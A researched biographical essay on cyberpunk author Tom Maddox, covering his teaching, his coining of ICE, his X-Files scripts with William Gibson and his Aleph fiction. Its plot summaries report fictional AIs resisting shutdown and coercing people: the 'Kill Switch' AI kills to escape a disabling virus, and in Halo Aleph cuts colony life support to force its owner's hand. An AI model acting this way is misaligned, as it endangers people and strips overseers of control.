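# Tom Maddox: English Teacher, Cyberpunk Writer and Collaborator of William Gibson

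## Who was Tom Maddox, and where did he stand among the cyberpunks?

Tom Maddox (1945–2022) was an American science fiction writer and a teacher of literature. He belonged to the cyberpunks, a group of writers who in the 1980s wrote about advanced computing and body technology in worlds of criminals, drifters and large corporations. He published only one novel, *Halo* (1991), and a handful of short stories, one of which, "Snake-Eyes", appeared in the group's defining anthology. He is known mainly through his longtime friend William Gibson, the most famous of the cyberpunks. Gibson took the term "ICE" (Intrusion Countermeasures Electronics) from Maddox and used it for the fictional defences that guard computer systems in his stories. The two men later co-wrote two episodes of the television series *The X-Files*.

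### Education, teaching and career

Daniel Thomas Maddox was born in October 1945 and came from Beckley, West Virginia, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Maddox, Tom*. His obituary in Locus, the American science fiction trade magazine, reports that he graduated from The Evergreen State College in Olympia, Washington, in 1975, took a PhD at American University in Washington, D.C., and later taught literature at Evergreen. He died of a stroke on 18 October 2022, aged 77.

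Returning to teach was not unusual for Evergreen graduates. The faculty list in Evergreen State College's *Course Catalog, 1991-1992* includes several, among them the economist Thomas Wommeldorf, who had also gone on to American University for his doctorate.

It is much less clear when Maddox taught at Evergreen, and in what post. Darren Wershler-Henry (1989) introduced him as a professor there in *Queen Victoria's Personal Spook, Psychic Legbreakers, Snakes and Catfood*, an interview with Gibson and Maddox for the Canadian magazine *Virus 23*. That is hard to reconcile with the college's catalogues from those years, which listed the faculty with their subjects, years of appointment and degrees. Evergreen State College's *Course Catalog, 1990-1991* does not list Maddox among the humanities faculty for 1989–90, and the next year's edition does not list him anywhere in the faculty for 1990–91.

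Maddox most likely held a visiting or temporary post. The printed rolls were incomplete, since the one for 1990–91 also omits Ursula Barry, who is listed in a register of past staff and students at Evergreen State College as a visiting teacher of social sciences that year. Maddox may instead have left by the autumn of 1989, making the magazine's description out of date, though Wershler-Henry had talked to him for about two hours. The word "professor" is little help in determining his position. The register's title for a teacher was "Member of the Faculty", and the rolls give no professorial ranks, so "professor" may have been just the ordinary word for someone who teaches at a college.

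The subject of his doctorate is also uncertain. An undated fan page, *Tom Maddox*, mentions critical articles on Gibson and on the spy novelist John le Carré, which are consistent with a literature degree but don't prove he had one.

Teaching literature at Evergreen was an unusual job. The college was small, with 138 faculty and just under 3,000 students in 1986–87, and many teachers worked in pairs or teams on full-time programmes that crossed disciplines. "Words and Music", a programme in Evergreen State College's *Course Catalog, 1988-1989*, put 48 students with two teachers for an academic year. It gave equal credit for literature and music history and included a research project. The humanities faculty combined literature with fields including philosophy, psychology, anthropology and religion, and one of their stated common themes was how people conceive of the nature of a person.

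Maddox's conversation in 1989 ranged just as widely. Within a few minutes he went from the novelist Umberto Eco to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience, and then to the view of Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, that consciousness amounts to little. It is unclear whether Evergreen gave him these interests or suited ones he already had.

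Maddox could be a patient explainer. Wershler-Henry, who was planning a master's thesis on the body in Gibson's fiction, asked about a feminist theorist's idea that women's bodies in postmodern novels serve as a map for men to follow. Gibson half agreed, then asked Maddox whether he was undermining himself. Maddox answered that an author who judges a reading of his own book is only one more interpreter of it. He thought it was legitimate to ask Gibson what he had meant by something, but no use asking him to certify a thesis, and he cited Eco's remark that a novel is a machine for generating interpretations.

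He came to fiction late, at 39, when the magazine *Omni* ran his first science fiction story, "The Mind Like a Strange Balloon", in June 1985. He published no more fiction after 1992. *Halo* appeared near the end of that period. Author Wars' *Tom Maddox*, an online bibliography, lists a *Locus* interview with him from October of the same year, titled "Owning a Thinktank". He wrote a column on the early internet for *Locus* from September 1992 to January 1995, and the television scripts followed in 1998 and 2000.

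### What cyberpunk was

The name "cyberpunk" joins "cybernetics", the study of control in machines and living things, to "punk". Rhizome's *The Queen of Cyberpunk*, an interview with the writer Pat Cadigan, quotes a common short definition in its introduction, "a combination of lowlife and high tech". In these stories, corporations hold most of the power, and thieves and hustlers have computers and surgical implants. Molly, one of Gibson's main characters, has mirrors over her eyes and razor blades under her nails.

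She appears in *Neuromancer* (1984), Gibson's first novel and the book most accounts of cyberpunk start with. Its hero, Case, breaks into computer systems through cyberspace, Gibson's word for a shared, computer-generated space that users enter through a direct link to the machine. Case thinks of his body as "meat" and would rather not live in it. Gibson had published only about half a dozen stories before the novel. It was the first to win all three of science fiction's Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards, which are major prizes in the field, and Larry McCaffery, in *An Interview with William Gibson*, gives it almost sole credit for launching the movement.

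That gives one book too much credit. *Neuromancer* brought cyberpunk its readers, but the Texan writer Bruce Sterling did more than Gibson to make its writers see themselves as a movement. Sterling edited *Cheap Truth*, a fanzine (a small amateur magazine) with a limited run and a combative tone, and then *Mirrorshades: The Cyberpunk Anthology* (1986), which included stories by Maddox and Cadigan. Rhizome seems about right in treating *Neuromancer* as the start of the genre and the anthology, two years later, as the point when a loose network of writers became a proper scene.

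Irritation with the rest of science fiction helped hold the group together. Maddox told Wershler-Henry that the field was "enormously conservative", and that its readers wanted some 1950s version of the future and resented Gibson for giving them the late twentieth century. Maddox had also reported the critics' case in a short biography of Gibson for a convention programme, where he said that many writers and readers found the work all surface and flash, with nothing ennobling in it. He thought such readers were unprepared for the issues Gibson raised. Maddox was Gibson's friend and hardly a neutral judge, and neither was Wershler-Henry, who wondered aloud whether the detractors were jealous.

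The "punk" in "cyberpunk" always fit more loosely than the "cyber". Gibson admitted that he had once considered getting a tall blue mohawk because audiences seemed to expect one. He also described two bikers in leather and chains who rode up to a New York bookshop where he was signing copies, and were visibly disappointed to find him in loafers and a button-down shirt.

### The inner and outer circles

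One literary critic writing about the movement considers who the cyberpunks were before turning to what cyberpunk is. The critic concedes to detractors within science fiction that the label was a publishers' marketing device, but argues that cyberpunk was also a school, roughly like a school of painters, made up of a generation of writers who acted as a group. They issued manifestos, picked quarrels in print, had their own fan magazines and anthologies, sat on convention panels, and wrote jacket blurbs for one another's books.

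On this view, the inner circle includes Sterling, as the group's chief propagandist, and Gibson, along with the novelists John Shirley, Rudy Rucker and Lewis Shiner. A more fluid outer circle consists of writers who had joined in at some point or to some degree, or whom others had enrolled without asking. The critic tentatively places Maddox in this outer circle, along with Cadigan, Greg Bear, Richard Kadrey, Marc Laidlaw, Lucius Shepard, Michael Swanwick and Walter Jon Williams, among others.

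The distinction therefore rests on how closely a writer was tied to the group, not on talent or success. According to Locus, Bear wrote more than 50 novels and won two Hugos and five Nebulas. Rhizome has since called Cadigan the queen of cyberpunk in a headline. She and Maddox both appeared in *Mirrorshades*, so inclusion was evidently not enough to put a writer at the centre of the group.

Style is secondary in this scheme. The critic finds that cyberpunk writers share themes and methods, but regards this common poetics as partly a result of membership. Writers who read and promote each other tend to grow alike. Maddox and Gibson are a fair example, since a term Maddox coined became a regular part of Gibson's fiction.

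The scheme is weakest in its outer circle, which groups writers who chose to join the movement with writers who were assigned to it by others. Maddox plainly chose to join. He gave Sterling a story for the group's anthology, *Mirrorshades*, and published criticism on Gibson. In 1989 he was a guest writer at ConText 89, a convention in Edmonton where Gibson was guest of honour, and he wrote the programme's biography of Gibson. The critic defines the school by just these sorts of activity. Timing and low output probably kept Maddox out of the inner circle. His first story came out a year after *Neuromancer*, and the anthology was five years old by the time he had a novel to show. The *Tom Maddox* fan page calls him "one of the original cyberpunk authors", which is fair enough if it means that he was in *Mirrorshades*.

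People were already arguing, and sometimes joking, about who counted as a cyberpunk when Wershler-Henry and his colleague Bruce Fletcher met the two friends in Edmonton. Wershler-Henry and Fletcher had brought "Cyberpunk 101", a reading list by Kadrey that the *Whole Earth Review* had printed that summer. Fletcher observed that once people accept a category like cyberpunk, they extend it backwards to older writers such as J. G. Ballard and William Burroughs. Wershler-Henry thought the list should carry a sticker warning that a canon was being formed.

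Gibson disowned many of the influences attributed to him. He disliked Raymond Chandler. He had hardly read Philip K. Dick, having read Thomas Pynchon instead, and Maddox backed him up. He did accept Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* and the novels of Alfred Bester. Since the leading cyberpunk did not recognise much of the tradition that others had assembled for him, there is a case for defining the group by its members and their dealings with one another.

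They then discussed Kadrey's own fiction. People had been telling Gibson that Kadrey's novel *Metrophage* was a rip-off and that he ought to take offence, but Gibson thought the book was dynamite. Maddox called it a true homage to Gibson and said Kadrey was not derivative at all. Maddox was vouching on tape for a fellow member of the outer circle, which is roughly how the critic says a school behaves.

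Unlike most of the other cyberpunks, Maddox belonged to the academic world that had begun to study them, and he criticized it bluntly. He said that visual artists grasped the structure of Gibson's books at once, while literary critics used "creaky old novelistic categories" that did not apply. Gibson agreed, saying that most of what he was seeing, even in *The Mississippi Review*, reminded him of men from the English department who had been forced to write rock criticism. That magazine's 1988 double issue had included Maddox's own story "In a Distant Landscape", which he later revised and built into *Halo*.

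## What did Maddox contribute to William Gibson's work?

Maddox's best-known contribution to Gibson's fiction is the term ICE. By his own account, he coined it in the manuscript of an unpublished story, which he showed to Gibson at a science fiction convention in Portland, Oregon. Gibson asked to use the acronym, and Maddox agreed.

That conversation must have taken place before July 1982, when *Omni* published Gibson's story "Burning Chrome", the first appearance of ICE in print. It may well have taken place before the autumn of 1981, when Gibson read the story aloud at a convention in Denver to four people, including Bruce Sterling. Maddox's word was in print about three years before his own first science fiction story.

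In Gibson's cyberspace, ICE often appears as a wall around valuable data, and a thief needs a program called an icebreaker to get through. The worst kind, black ICE, can kill intruders because their nervous systems are connected to the machine. In *Count Zero* (1986), a young hacker named Bobby Newmark tries out an icebreaker borrowed from a friend. He doesn't know that it is a stolen prototype and that he is the test subject, and the ICE he runs into nearly destroys his nervous system.

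The word "ice" probably appealed to Gibson because people see cyberspace as a place, so its security programs needed a visible form, and ice is cold, solid and breakable. The acronym fits less well because the "E" stands for "electronics" and the programs are software. The novelist Melissa Scott later wrote the term as "IC(E)" to get around this problem.

Only part of the origin story has support beyond Maddox's word. At the back of *Neuromancer*, published within about two years of his first using the term, Gibson thanked "Tom Maddox, the inventor of ICE", in a short list that also included Sterling, Lewis Shiner and John Shirley. He did not mention Portland, the manuscript or the request for permission. There is little reason to doubt those details, since Maddox already had the credit and little to gain by embellishing the story. But because Maddox's manuscript stayed unpublished, it is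 unclear how much of the idea came from him along with the word. Either man may have come up with the defences that kill.

Programmers knew of Maddox's claim too. A 1993 entry for *ice* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, credited the term to "USENETter Tom Maddox". (Usenet was a network of public discussion groups that predates the web.) The editors called ICE a contrived acronym and wrote that nobody was using it seriously yet, though many hackers liked the metaphor. They kept both the credit and this assessment when they updated the entry in early 1996. The credit is weak independent evidence, since the editors could have learned of it from Gibson's novel or Maddox's own posts. In 1999 a Californian company called Network ICE built a real intrusion detection system and named it BlackICE. Game designers have used the term since the 1980s and 1990s, from the card game *Netrunner*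 to *Cyberpunk 2077*.

### The 1989 interview

In the joint interview at ConText 89 in Edmonton, Maddox spoke as a critic of Gibson's books. Wershler-Henry asked what happens to the self in a society of downloaded minds, clones and replaceable body parts. He suggested that Molly's mirrors and blades protect what is left of her inner life. Maddox thought this reading too traditional. He said that the implants were adaptations and that the self in Gibson's fiction was "sort of open to negotiation on a particular day". Gibson said he agreed.

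They then discussed Case's contempt for his own body in *Neuromancer*. Gibson said Case was in denial. Maddox pointed to the line in which Case falls into the prison of his own flesh, and cited Lakoff, whose book *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* is about how people categorise the world. Maddox thought Lakoff's theory of bodily knowledge fitted Gibson's worlds, where people know things by perceiving them. On this reading, Case is wrong, and perhaps women have to teach him that the prison of the flesh is the only place there is.

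This is a good reading of *Neuromancer*, because in cyberspace Gibson's hackers can only deal with abstract data by moving through it as if it were a place.

A little later, though, Maddox took nearly the opposite view. He complained that Wershler-Henry's categories, such as the self and the woman's body as a map, did not belong to the books. He said cyberspace was a new category, not an analogue of the self or of sex, and that perhaps the whole idea of a body or a self was irrelevant. He thought literary criticism was archaic compared with the discussions of "cognitive engineering" then going on at universities and corporations. He also cited Minsky's description of consciousness as a debugging trace, the record a program leaves as it runs so programmers can find its faults. Maddox compared consciousness to a little froth on top of something larger.

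These positions are hard to reconcile, because if all knowledge is embodied, the body can hardly be irrelevant to books about knowledge. Maddox may only have meant that critics should not start with ready-made terms. He may also have been speaking loosely, since this was a conversation and everyone in the room had a hangover.

Gibson's agreement should not count for much here, because he said he could sit with 20 people who had 20 theories and tell each of them they were right. When Maddox said he thought Gibson shared Minsky's view, Gibson did not confirm it. He replied with a line from Maddox's story "Snake-Eyes" about a snake wanting catfood. In the story, a man's higher thoughts conflict with his brainstem, and Gibson added that he had been running on brainstem himself the night before.

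Gibson was much more definite about downloading minds into machines. Wershler-Henry had asked how much self the characters have at the end of *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), where two dead people and two artificial personalities live on inside a device called the Aleph. Gibson said the book raised that question and he couldn't answer it. But he thought people who seriously considered downloading were "crazier than a sackful of rats", and called the idea monstrous. He was equally baffled by the engineers at the software company Autodesk who were trying to build cyberspace. He had meant it as a metaphor for his ambivalence about the media. When Gibson made a crude joke about a possible use for a virtual reality glove, Maddox told him to put it in a book and someone would build it. Maddox offered no opinion of his own on downloading.

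Gibson described a meeting in Los Angeles about a sequel to the *Alien* films. His limousine driver had told him a sad story about once being a television producer in Yugoslavia. When Gibson repeated it at the meeting, a woman from the studio answered, "Don't they all have a story." He said studios always bring someone like her, a psychic leg-breaker, to keep writers in line. Within a decade he and Maddox were writing for television, and they found television people much easier to deal with.

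### How the television scripts came about

Maddox stayed close to Gibson in the years between, and people online treated him as a source of news. In April 1992, readers of a cyberpunk group on Usenet were arguing about *Agrippa*, Gibson's work on a computer disk containing a virus. Some of the posts survive in *Conversations from the Echo Network (April 1992)* (1992), a sample collected by a programmer on the project. One reader suspected an April Fools' joke but noted that "even Tom Maddox, who knows Gibson" seemed to have confirmed it. Maddox then explained that it was part of an expensive limited edition, that Gibson believed buyers had already taken every copy, and that the text was an autobiographical poem of about ten pages.

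In Daily Radar's *Mulder and Scully Go FPS* (2000), an interview for a video game site, Maddox recalled that he and Gibson had long wanted to collaborate. One night on the phone they agreed that it would be fun to write for *The X-Files*. The series followed two FBI agents who investigate the paranormal, Fox Mulder, who believes in it, and Dana Scully, who doesn't. The show was filming in Vancouver, where Gibson lived. Gibson got himself invited to the set, met the show's creator, Chris Carter, and told him that he and a friend had an episode in mind.

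Carter was already working on an episode with Gibson in January 1997, more than a year before the broadcast, according to a news item reprinted by the fan site Eat the Corn (1997). Progress was slow, and Carter and his executive producer, Frank Spotnitz, had other priorities for much of that time. Strachan (1998), in *Gibson writes this Sunday's X-Files*, described how Gibson, Maddox and Carter worked out the story on index cards over consecutive weekends at Carter's apartment, in the dark because Carter had no lamps.

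Gibson remembered Carter as a gentle editor. After seeing the first pages, Carter suggested that the story might work better if Mulder and Scully drove it. From then on he mostly commented on what each agent would or would not do. But Carter and Spotnitz also revised the script themselves, giving the main guest character more attitude and changing how the agents respond to her. At least four people therefore contributed to the finished episode.

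### "Kill Switch"

"Kill Switch" aired on 15 February 1998, and 18.04 million people watched it. It opens with a sick man at a laptop in a Washington diner, trying to get into a computer system. A voice on the phone tells several drug dealers, and then two US marshals, that someone they are hunting is in the diner. They all arrive, the shooting starts, and the man at the laptop dies in the crossfire. Mulder recognises him as Donald Gelman, a Silicon Valley pioneer who disappeared in 1979.

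Gelman wrote a set of interlocking viruses and released them onto the internet to evolve, and they became a conscious artificial intelligence. Esther Nairn, a programmer, and David Markham, who handled the hardware, helped him look after it. In the transcript at The X Files Transcripts Archive, Esther explains that it began to show intention as well as consciousness, and that one day it would not come when they called. Gelman then wrote the Kill Switch, a virus to find and disable it, and put it on a CD that plays the Platters' "Twilight Time".

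The AI kills to protect itself, using rival criminals against Gelman and a military satellite against everyone else. It monitors communications and can recognise Esther's voice, so she has not used a phone in over a month. But it needs hardware and a fast connection, which Mulder traces to a trailer on a derelict chicken farm in Virginia.

Inside, Mulder finds Markham dead in a virtual reality headset, and the machinery seizes him too. He wakes up in a hospital where surgeons have cut off one arm and then the other, while a nurse urges him to tell them about the Kill Switch. Scully kicks the door in, knocks out three nurses and asks him the same thing. He shows her his missing arms, and when she only asks again about the virus, he realises that she isn't real.

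Goody and Mackay (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and the (post-)human in The X-Files*, describe the AI as a voiceless, unnamed "it". It isn't quite voiceless, since the voice on the phone in the opening scenes is evidently the AI's, but they are right that viewers know it almost entirely by what it does. They also point out how often the characters talk about it as a child or a pet. Esther speaks of "weaning" it, later calls it wildlife, and says "here, kitty" as she walks up to the trailer.

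Esther wants to upload her memories and consciousness into the AI's network. She and Markham were lovers, and they had planned to upload together, give up their bodies and live together forever. Gelman forbade it because he feared the AI he had created and what would happen if other people followed them. At the trailer, the AI gives Mulder electric shocks until Scully puts the disc into its drive, then lets him go. Esther stays behind, restarts the satellite's targeting, straps herself into the harness and uploads just before the beam destroys the trailer with her body inside.

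The script leaves open whether this works. Scully says that Esther is dead and that electrons in a circuit are not life. Mulder answers that people are only electrical and chemical impulses in a bag of meat and bones. Then "BITE ME", Esther's insult to Scully when they first met, appears on a computer belonging to Mulder's hacker friends, the Lone Gunmen. In the last scene, a camera watches children from another trailer, in Nebraska.

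This is a much more sympathetic view of uploading than Gibson had expressed in 1989. Goody and Mackay call Esther's version of it romanticised, and it appealed to some of the people Gibson had thought crazy. The next day Williams (1998), in *[TV] X-FILES "Killswitch"*, told the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, that he would class Esther as "definitely extropian". Maddox may have been more sympathetic to the idea than Gibson, but the episode may also have romanticised uploading because a doomed love affair makes good television.

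Other details are no better as clues to who wrote what. At his laptop, Gelman quotes *King Lear* on the pain of having a thankless child. The quotation could come from Maddox, who taught literature, or from Gibson, who joked in 1989 about his own habits as an English major. The front company that pays for the trailer's connection is called Aleph Industries. Aleph is the name of both the machine intelligence in Maddox's novel *Halo* and a device in Gibson's *Mona Lisa Overdrive*.

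Most critics liked "Kill Switch." *Reopening The X-Files* (2012), a later review on the science fiction site Tor.com, called it a decent old story with new technology, which seems fair. The series had already featured a murderous computer in its first season, and Mulder had used a virus against that one too. The new elements were mostly the network and the love story. The episode took 22 days to film, cost more than any other from the show's original run in Vancouver, and won an Emmy for its editing.

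### "First Person Shooter"

Carter invited the pair to write another. McIntyre (2000), in *Games Without Frontiers*, reported that they meant it for the sixth season, but Gibson had a novel to finish and a book tour, and Carter was hard to pin down. They brought him half a dozen story fragments. The first one they tried to develop sent Mulder and Scully to the set of a popular television show, and they made no progress until they changed the setting to a computer game company. According to Spotnitz, Gibson and Maddox turned in two acts, he and Carter reworked them to feel more like the series, and the pair then turned in the other two.

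Gibson's comments on this script are the best evidence of how he and Maddox divided the work. He told McIntyre that Maddox kept it true to the culture of computer gaming and supplied the language of the industry and its stock option deals. Gibson did not understand the deals, though the villains' greed depends on them. McIntyre added that Maddox was also the authority on technology for "Kill Switch".

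Maddox told Daily Radar that neither he nor Gibson was a serious gamer, and that he knew the games largely from watching his son play. He also had little control over the final version. He had wanted to put the company in a penthouse, but many of the rewrites were meant to make the episode cheap enough to film. The company ended up in California, but when the interviewer asked whether it was in Texas, Maddox couldn't remember.

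The company is testing a virtual reality game that players enter in person, wearing combat gear. A female character called Maitreya shoots a player dead, leaving a real bullet wound, then beheads the expert who goes in to stop her. The Lone Gunmen, consultants on the game, get trapped inside, and Mulder goes in after them. Phoebe, a programmer, admits to Scully that she created Maitreya for her own project, as an outlet in a company full of men, and that the character got into the game. Scully joins Mulder, and they fight Maitreya until Phoebe gives a command that destroys the game. At the end, Maitreya reappears on a screen with Scully's face.

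Gibson said he and Maddox had tried hard not to repeat "Kill Switch" in "First Person Shooter". The setting and tone are different, but much of the plot is the same. In both episodes, a program escapes from its maker and kills people, Mulder gets caught in a virtual world, and the program survives the attempt to destroy it.

Maddox was more interested in the argument about violent games, which had become bitter after the Columbine school shooting the year before. He and Gibson gave each agent one side of it. Scully asks why anyone would add to the violence in the world, and Mulder tells her that boys like to play games. Maddox said that the episode had no message, but he himself thought that violent games gave people like the Columbine killers a way to express an obsession they already had, and that working things out in the imagination did more good than harm. He accepted, though, that parents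 should decide what suited young children.

He expected gamers to complain about what was technically possible. The episode aired on 27 February 2000 to an audience of 15.31 million, and the reviews were mostly negative for other reasons. Kenneth Silber of Space.com found plenty of mayhem but little drama, and no reason to care about the characters. The A.V. Club, which had given "Kill Switch" a B+, gave this episode a D−. Robert Shearman, who co-wrote a critical guide to the series, gave "Kill Switch" four stars out of five and this episode one. The episode did win Emmys for its visual effects and sound mixing, and Gillian Anderson, who played Scully, counted it among her favourites because she got to wear heavy metal and fire enormous guns.

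## What did his own fiction say about minds and machines?

More than a decade before "Kill Switch", Maddox created an artificial intelligence called Aleph in his own fiction. It runs a space station in two of his short stories and a much larger one in *Halo*. The name probably comes from "The Aleph", a Jorge Luis Borges story about a point in a Buenos Aires cellar from which one can see everything in the world. Maddox's Aleph was in print at least two years before the one in Gibson's *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, so if either man borrowed the name from the other, it was probably Gibson.

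Aleph first appeared in "The Mind Like a Strange Balloon", published in the June 1985 issue of *Omni*. The fullest account of the plot is an admirer's 2015 customer review on desertcart's shopping page, *Halo Paperback*. A corporation called SenTrax has installed Aleph on Athena Station, a small research and industrial station in Earth orbit. The system seems to be malfunctioning, so the company sends a troubleshooter, Jerry Chapman. In fact, Aleph is evolving beyond its design through its contact with Diana Heywood, a blind scientist who plugs herself into its systems to see.

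Maddox adapted the title from the French artist Odilon Redon's 1882 print *The Eye Like a Strange Balloon Mounts Toward Infinity*, which shows an eyeball rising into the sky as a balloon. Changing "eye" to "mind" suits a story in which a machine gives a woman sight and gains a mind from her. Maddox also used Redon's full title, with the same change, for a chapter of *Halo*.

### "Snake-Eyes"

*Omni* published Maddox's second story, "Snake-Eyes," in April 1986, and *Mirrorshades* reprinted it the same year. It opens with George Jordan, a former Air Force sergeant, vomiting cat food on his kitchen floor. He blames the wires that Air Force surgeons put in his head so that he could serve on the A-230, a combat aircraft so unstable that each control surface needs its own bank of computers. Two cables plugged into his neck joined his nerves to the plane, and he loved it. Then Congress ended a war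 in Thailand, and the Air Force discharged him with the hardware still in place.

About a month later he found himself emptying his refrigerator, sucking raw eggs out of their shells and eating butter in chunks. He says he was sitting there, but "it was like somebody else was at home". He calls that somebody the snake. Military doctors told him the problem was psychiatric. SenTrax offered him a job and he refused, but he called back after eating the cat food.

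On Athena Station a surgeon, Charley Hughes, and his colleague Hamilton Innis show George a hologram of his own brain. The implant connects to a region that humans supposedly inherited from reptiles, then to the emotional centres above it, and then to the neocortex, which ought to be in charge. Hughes concludes that the oldest part has taken control. (Maddox was using the "triune brain", a theory popular at the time that most neuroscientists have since dropped.) The artificial neurons have become part of George's brain, so nobody can remove them. Hughes says George can instead learn to control these appetites by working with Aleph.

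George asks Lizzie Heinz, who has the same implant, what SenTrax wants from him. She says they are both peripherals, parts for the machine. Aleph has cameras, radiation detectors and satellite receivers, but she calls these inputs dumb, and Aleph wants to use people. She also insists that Aleph is a person, or perhaps "a whole bunch of people". The narrator, more strangely, describes Aleph as an endless series of awarenesses in which any thought can become the object of another, so that strictly speaking there is no Aleph. Lizzie sees Aleph as a friend would, and Maddox gives readers no reason to think she knows more about it than the narrator does.

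For three weeks George plugs into Aleph every day. He starts to perceive bits of the electromagnetic spectrum instead of colours, and structured sounds instead of words. One night he finds Lizzie lying in a corridor and attacks her. She claws his face, and each of them recognises the snake in the other. In the morning Aleph tells him there is no snake. The implant is part of him, and he can no longer evade responsibility for what he does.

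George goes outside in a spacesuit to kill himself. When the snake shows him a picture of a burning aircraft and wants to kill something, he aims the suit at Earth and squeezes the triggers, intending to kill the snake along with himself. The title partly refers to this moment, since snake eyes is also the losing throw of two ones at dice. The snake is frightened. Then a robot tug catches George with sticky lines and hauls him back to the station.

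Lizzie, who once cut her own wrists, explains to George that he has won. Once the snake understands that he would die rather than obey it, he is its master. But Aleph had arranged the whole crisis. During those three weeks it was provoking the snake while stopping it from acting, in order to force a showdown. Aleph had therefore lectured George on his responsibility for an attack it had worked to bring on. Lizzie had let her own snake take over that night for the same purpose. An earlier candidate, Paul Coen, had thrown himself out of an airlock. Hughes, who thinks of the procedure as "artificial evolution", excuses it on the grounds that George was already dying of the implant, but nobody asked George whether he wanted it.

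The story therefore ends with George in control of the snake but under Aleph's control. Maddox uses the word "incubus" for both intruders. At the start, George imagines asking SenTrax for help with "this incubus that wants to take possession of my soul". Near the end, Aleph thinks of itself as an incubus that crawls into human brains and sucks out tastes, colours, lust and anger, none of which it can have without people. Aleph is no simple villain, since it depends on the people it uses and is happy that George survived. But it also expects others to die, and plans to mourn them and carry on.

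It is much less clear whether the snake exists. Aleph, Innis and Lizzie all deny it, but the snake has lines of dialogue, and Lizzie calls it the snake again in the last scene. Maddox may have wanted to allow both readings, since a man would behave in much the same way whether he had an alien thing in his head or could not face his own appetites.

"Snake-Eyes" was republished more widely than anything else he wrote. Gardner Dozois, who edited the field's main annual anthology, chose it for his 1987 volume. According to *Tom Maddox*, his entry in the Science Fiction Awards Database, it came 21st among short stories in that year's *Locus* readers' poll. Author Wars' *Tom Maddox Bibliography* lists translations in seven languages, including Finnish and Portuguese. Most of them were probably made because the story was in *Mirrorshades*.

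### Stories without Aleph

Maddox then set Aleph aside for a while with "Spirit of the Night", which *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* published in September 1987. Someone kidnaps a man's wife during a business deal over biological computers, and her electronic records vanish too. He returns to the hacking of his youth, finds his old college mentor, and blackmails the company he suspects before learning that something else may be responsible. The danger in this story is that a person can disappear from the records as well as physically, and this time nobody has wires in their head.

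"The Robot and the One You Love" followed in *Omni* in March 1988. Ellen Datlow, the magazine's fiction editor, reprinted it in a 1992 anthology, and Maddox later let a translator include it in a Spanish collection, *HALO y Otros Relatos* (2020), along with the novel and three other stories. Author Wars lists "Baby Strange" in the April 1989 issue of *Omni*. That story is not in the Spanish book, and the awards database, which records reprints of five of his other stories, does not list it.

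Two more titles, "Florida" and "Gaia in Silicon", are minor. The admirer on desertcart counted eight short titles but only about six distinct stories, since one was probably an excerpt from *Halo* and another was just a few paragraphs long.

### *Halo*

Maddox put the novel together partly from earlier work. Aleph, Chapman and Heywood return from "The Mind Like a Strange Balloon", and Lizzie returns from "Snake-Eyes", now named Lizzie Jordan, which suggests that she married George. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Maddox also reused "In a Distant Landscape" and published the first chapter as "Burning, Burning" in the online magazine *Quanta* in February 1991. Tor published the book that November.

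*Halo* has a new hero, Mikhail Gonzales, an auditor who investigates SenTrax's own divisions. He works with a memex, a portable computer that serves as his memory and assistant. The engineer Vannevar Bush coined the word in 1945 for an imaginary desk that would store and link all of a person's records. The book opens in Seattle, where Gonzales fasts for two days, undresses and climbs into a steel "egg". He plugs cables into sockets in the back of his neck, and the egg fills with warm liquid. The egg lets him relive his last assignment, in Myanmar, with all his senses. Ordinary virtual reality requires users to play along with the illusion, but people who wake from the egg often seem lost, as if the real world were the dream.

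The egg matters to the rest of the plot because, if a simulation can be as full as waking life, a man who lives only in a simulation may not have lost very much. Maddox prepared readers for this idea with an epigraph from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who wrote that everything is destined to return as simulation.

The Myanmar scenes also show how much people have already handed over to machines. As Gonzales flies out, partisans fire missiles at his plane. Its computer takes over and dodges them while the pilot's hands only rest on the stick, then announces that the danger lasted 6.89 seconds. The pilot of a fighter that pulls alongside has twin cables running from the base of the neck, much like George Jordan's. Earlier, when a driverless tour cart tried to change money for Gonzales on the black market, he threatened to report it. None of this surprises him. He looks forward to telling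 the memex about a shifty local manager and is sure it will think as he does.

SenTrax then sends him to Halo City, a huge colony run by Aleph. It is at L5, a point in space where an object can keep a steady position relative to the Earth and the Moon. The publisher's blurb calls Gonzales a freelance, but in an excerpt from *Halo* on ManyBooks he identifies himself, for the record, as a "senior employee of Internal Affairs Division, SenTrax". He therefore has more to lose than a freelance would when he changes sides.

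He is there to watch an experiment on Jerry Chapman, who is in a coma after a shellfish toxin wrecked his body. Diana Heywood, Chapman's former lover, has had her sight restored by surgery and wants to be with him. SenTrax doesn't trust her because it once dismissed her for unauthorised work with Aleph. The other participants are the Interface Collective, people with neurological illnesses or oddities who have connected themselves to Aleph. Many function better through the link, and Aleph gets a wider sample of human minds. Lizzie speaks for them to the rest of the colony.

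This looks like a fairer bargain than the one in "Snake-Eyes", because the members chose it. Lizzie's history makes it look less fair, though. Aleph first picked her out of SenTrax's personnel files using a psychological profile, and Hughes then gave her the implant that nearly killed her.

To save Chapman, Aleph and the Collective work together to keep his mind running while his body fails, and they hope eventually to make it independent of his body. He lives in a simulated cabin by a lake, where he is healthy again. Diana, Lizzie, Gonzales and Aleph join him there in simulated bodies, and the memex gets one too. The memex has begun to have a mind of its own, as has the assistant that belongs to Gonzales's boss, Traynor.

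Traynor, who wants a seat on SenTrax's board, has Chapman's body disconnected while the others are still linked to him. Chapman survives as part of the system. Aleph then stops running the colony's life support, and SenTrax has to give in.

Readers disagree about what Aleph is doing at this point. Kirkus Reviews (1991) described it as annoyed and retaliating, which would mean it takes several thousand hostages or more. The admirer on desertcart wrote that Aleph abandons its duties, and that Gonzales and his friends have to understand its dilemma before the colony dies. That makes Aleph closer to someone who stops working in a crisis. Either way, the people of Halo City depend on Aleph, and SenTrax, which owns it, can't overrule it because nobody else can keep the air breathable. Maddox had been preparing this dependence for years. In "Snake-Eyes", Lizzie walks into Athena Station's command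 room and notices how small and disused it is, since Aleph handles both the routine and the emergencies.

Aleph has that power whether or not it is conscious. In his review of *Halo* (1992) for the magazine *SF Eye*, Alan Wexelblat wrote that Aleph has consciousness, or an imitation so good that Aleph itself cannot tell the difference. Aleph is very different from the murderous program in "Kill Switch", whose feelings viewers can only guess at, although both plots involve lovers and a mind that outlives its body in a machine.

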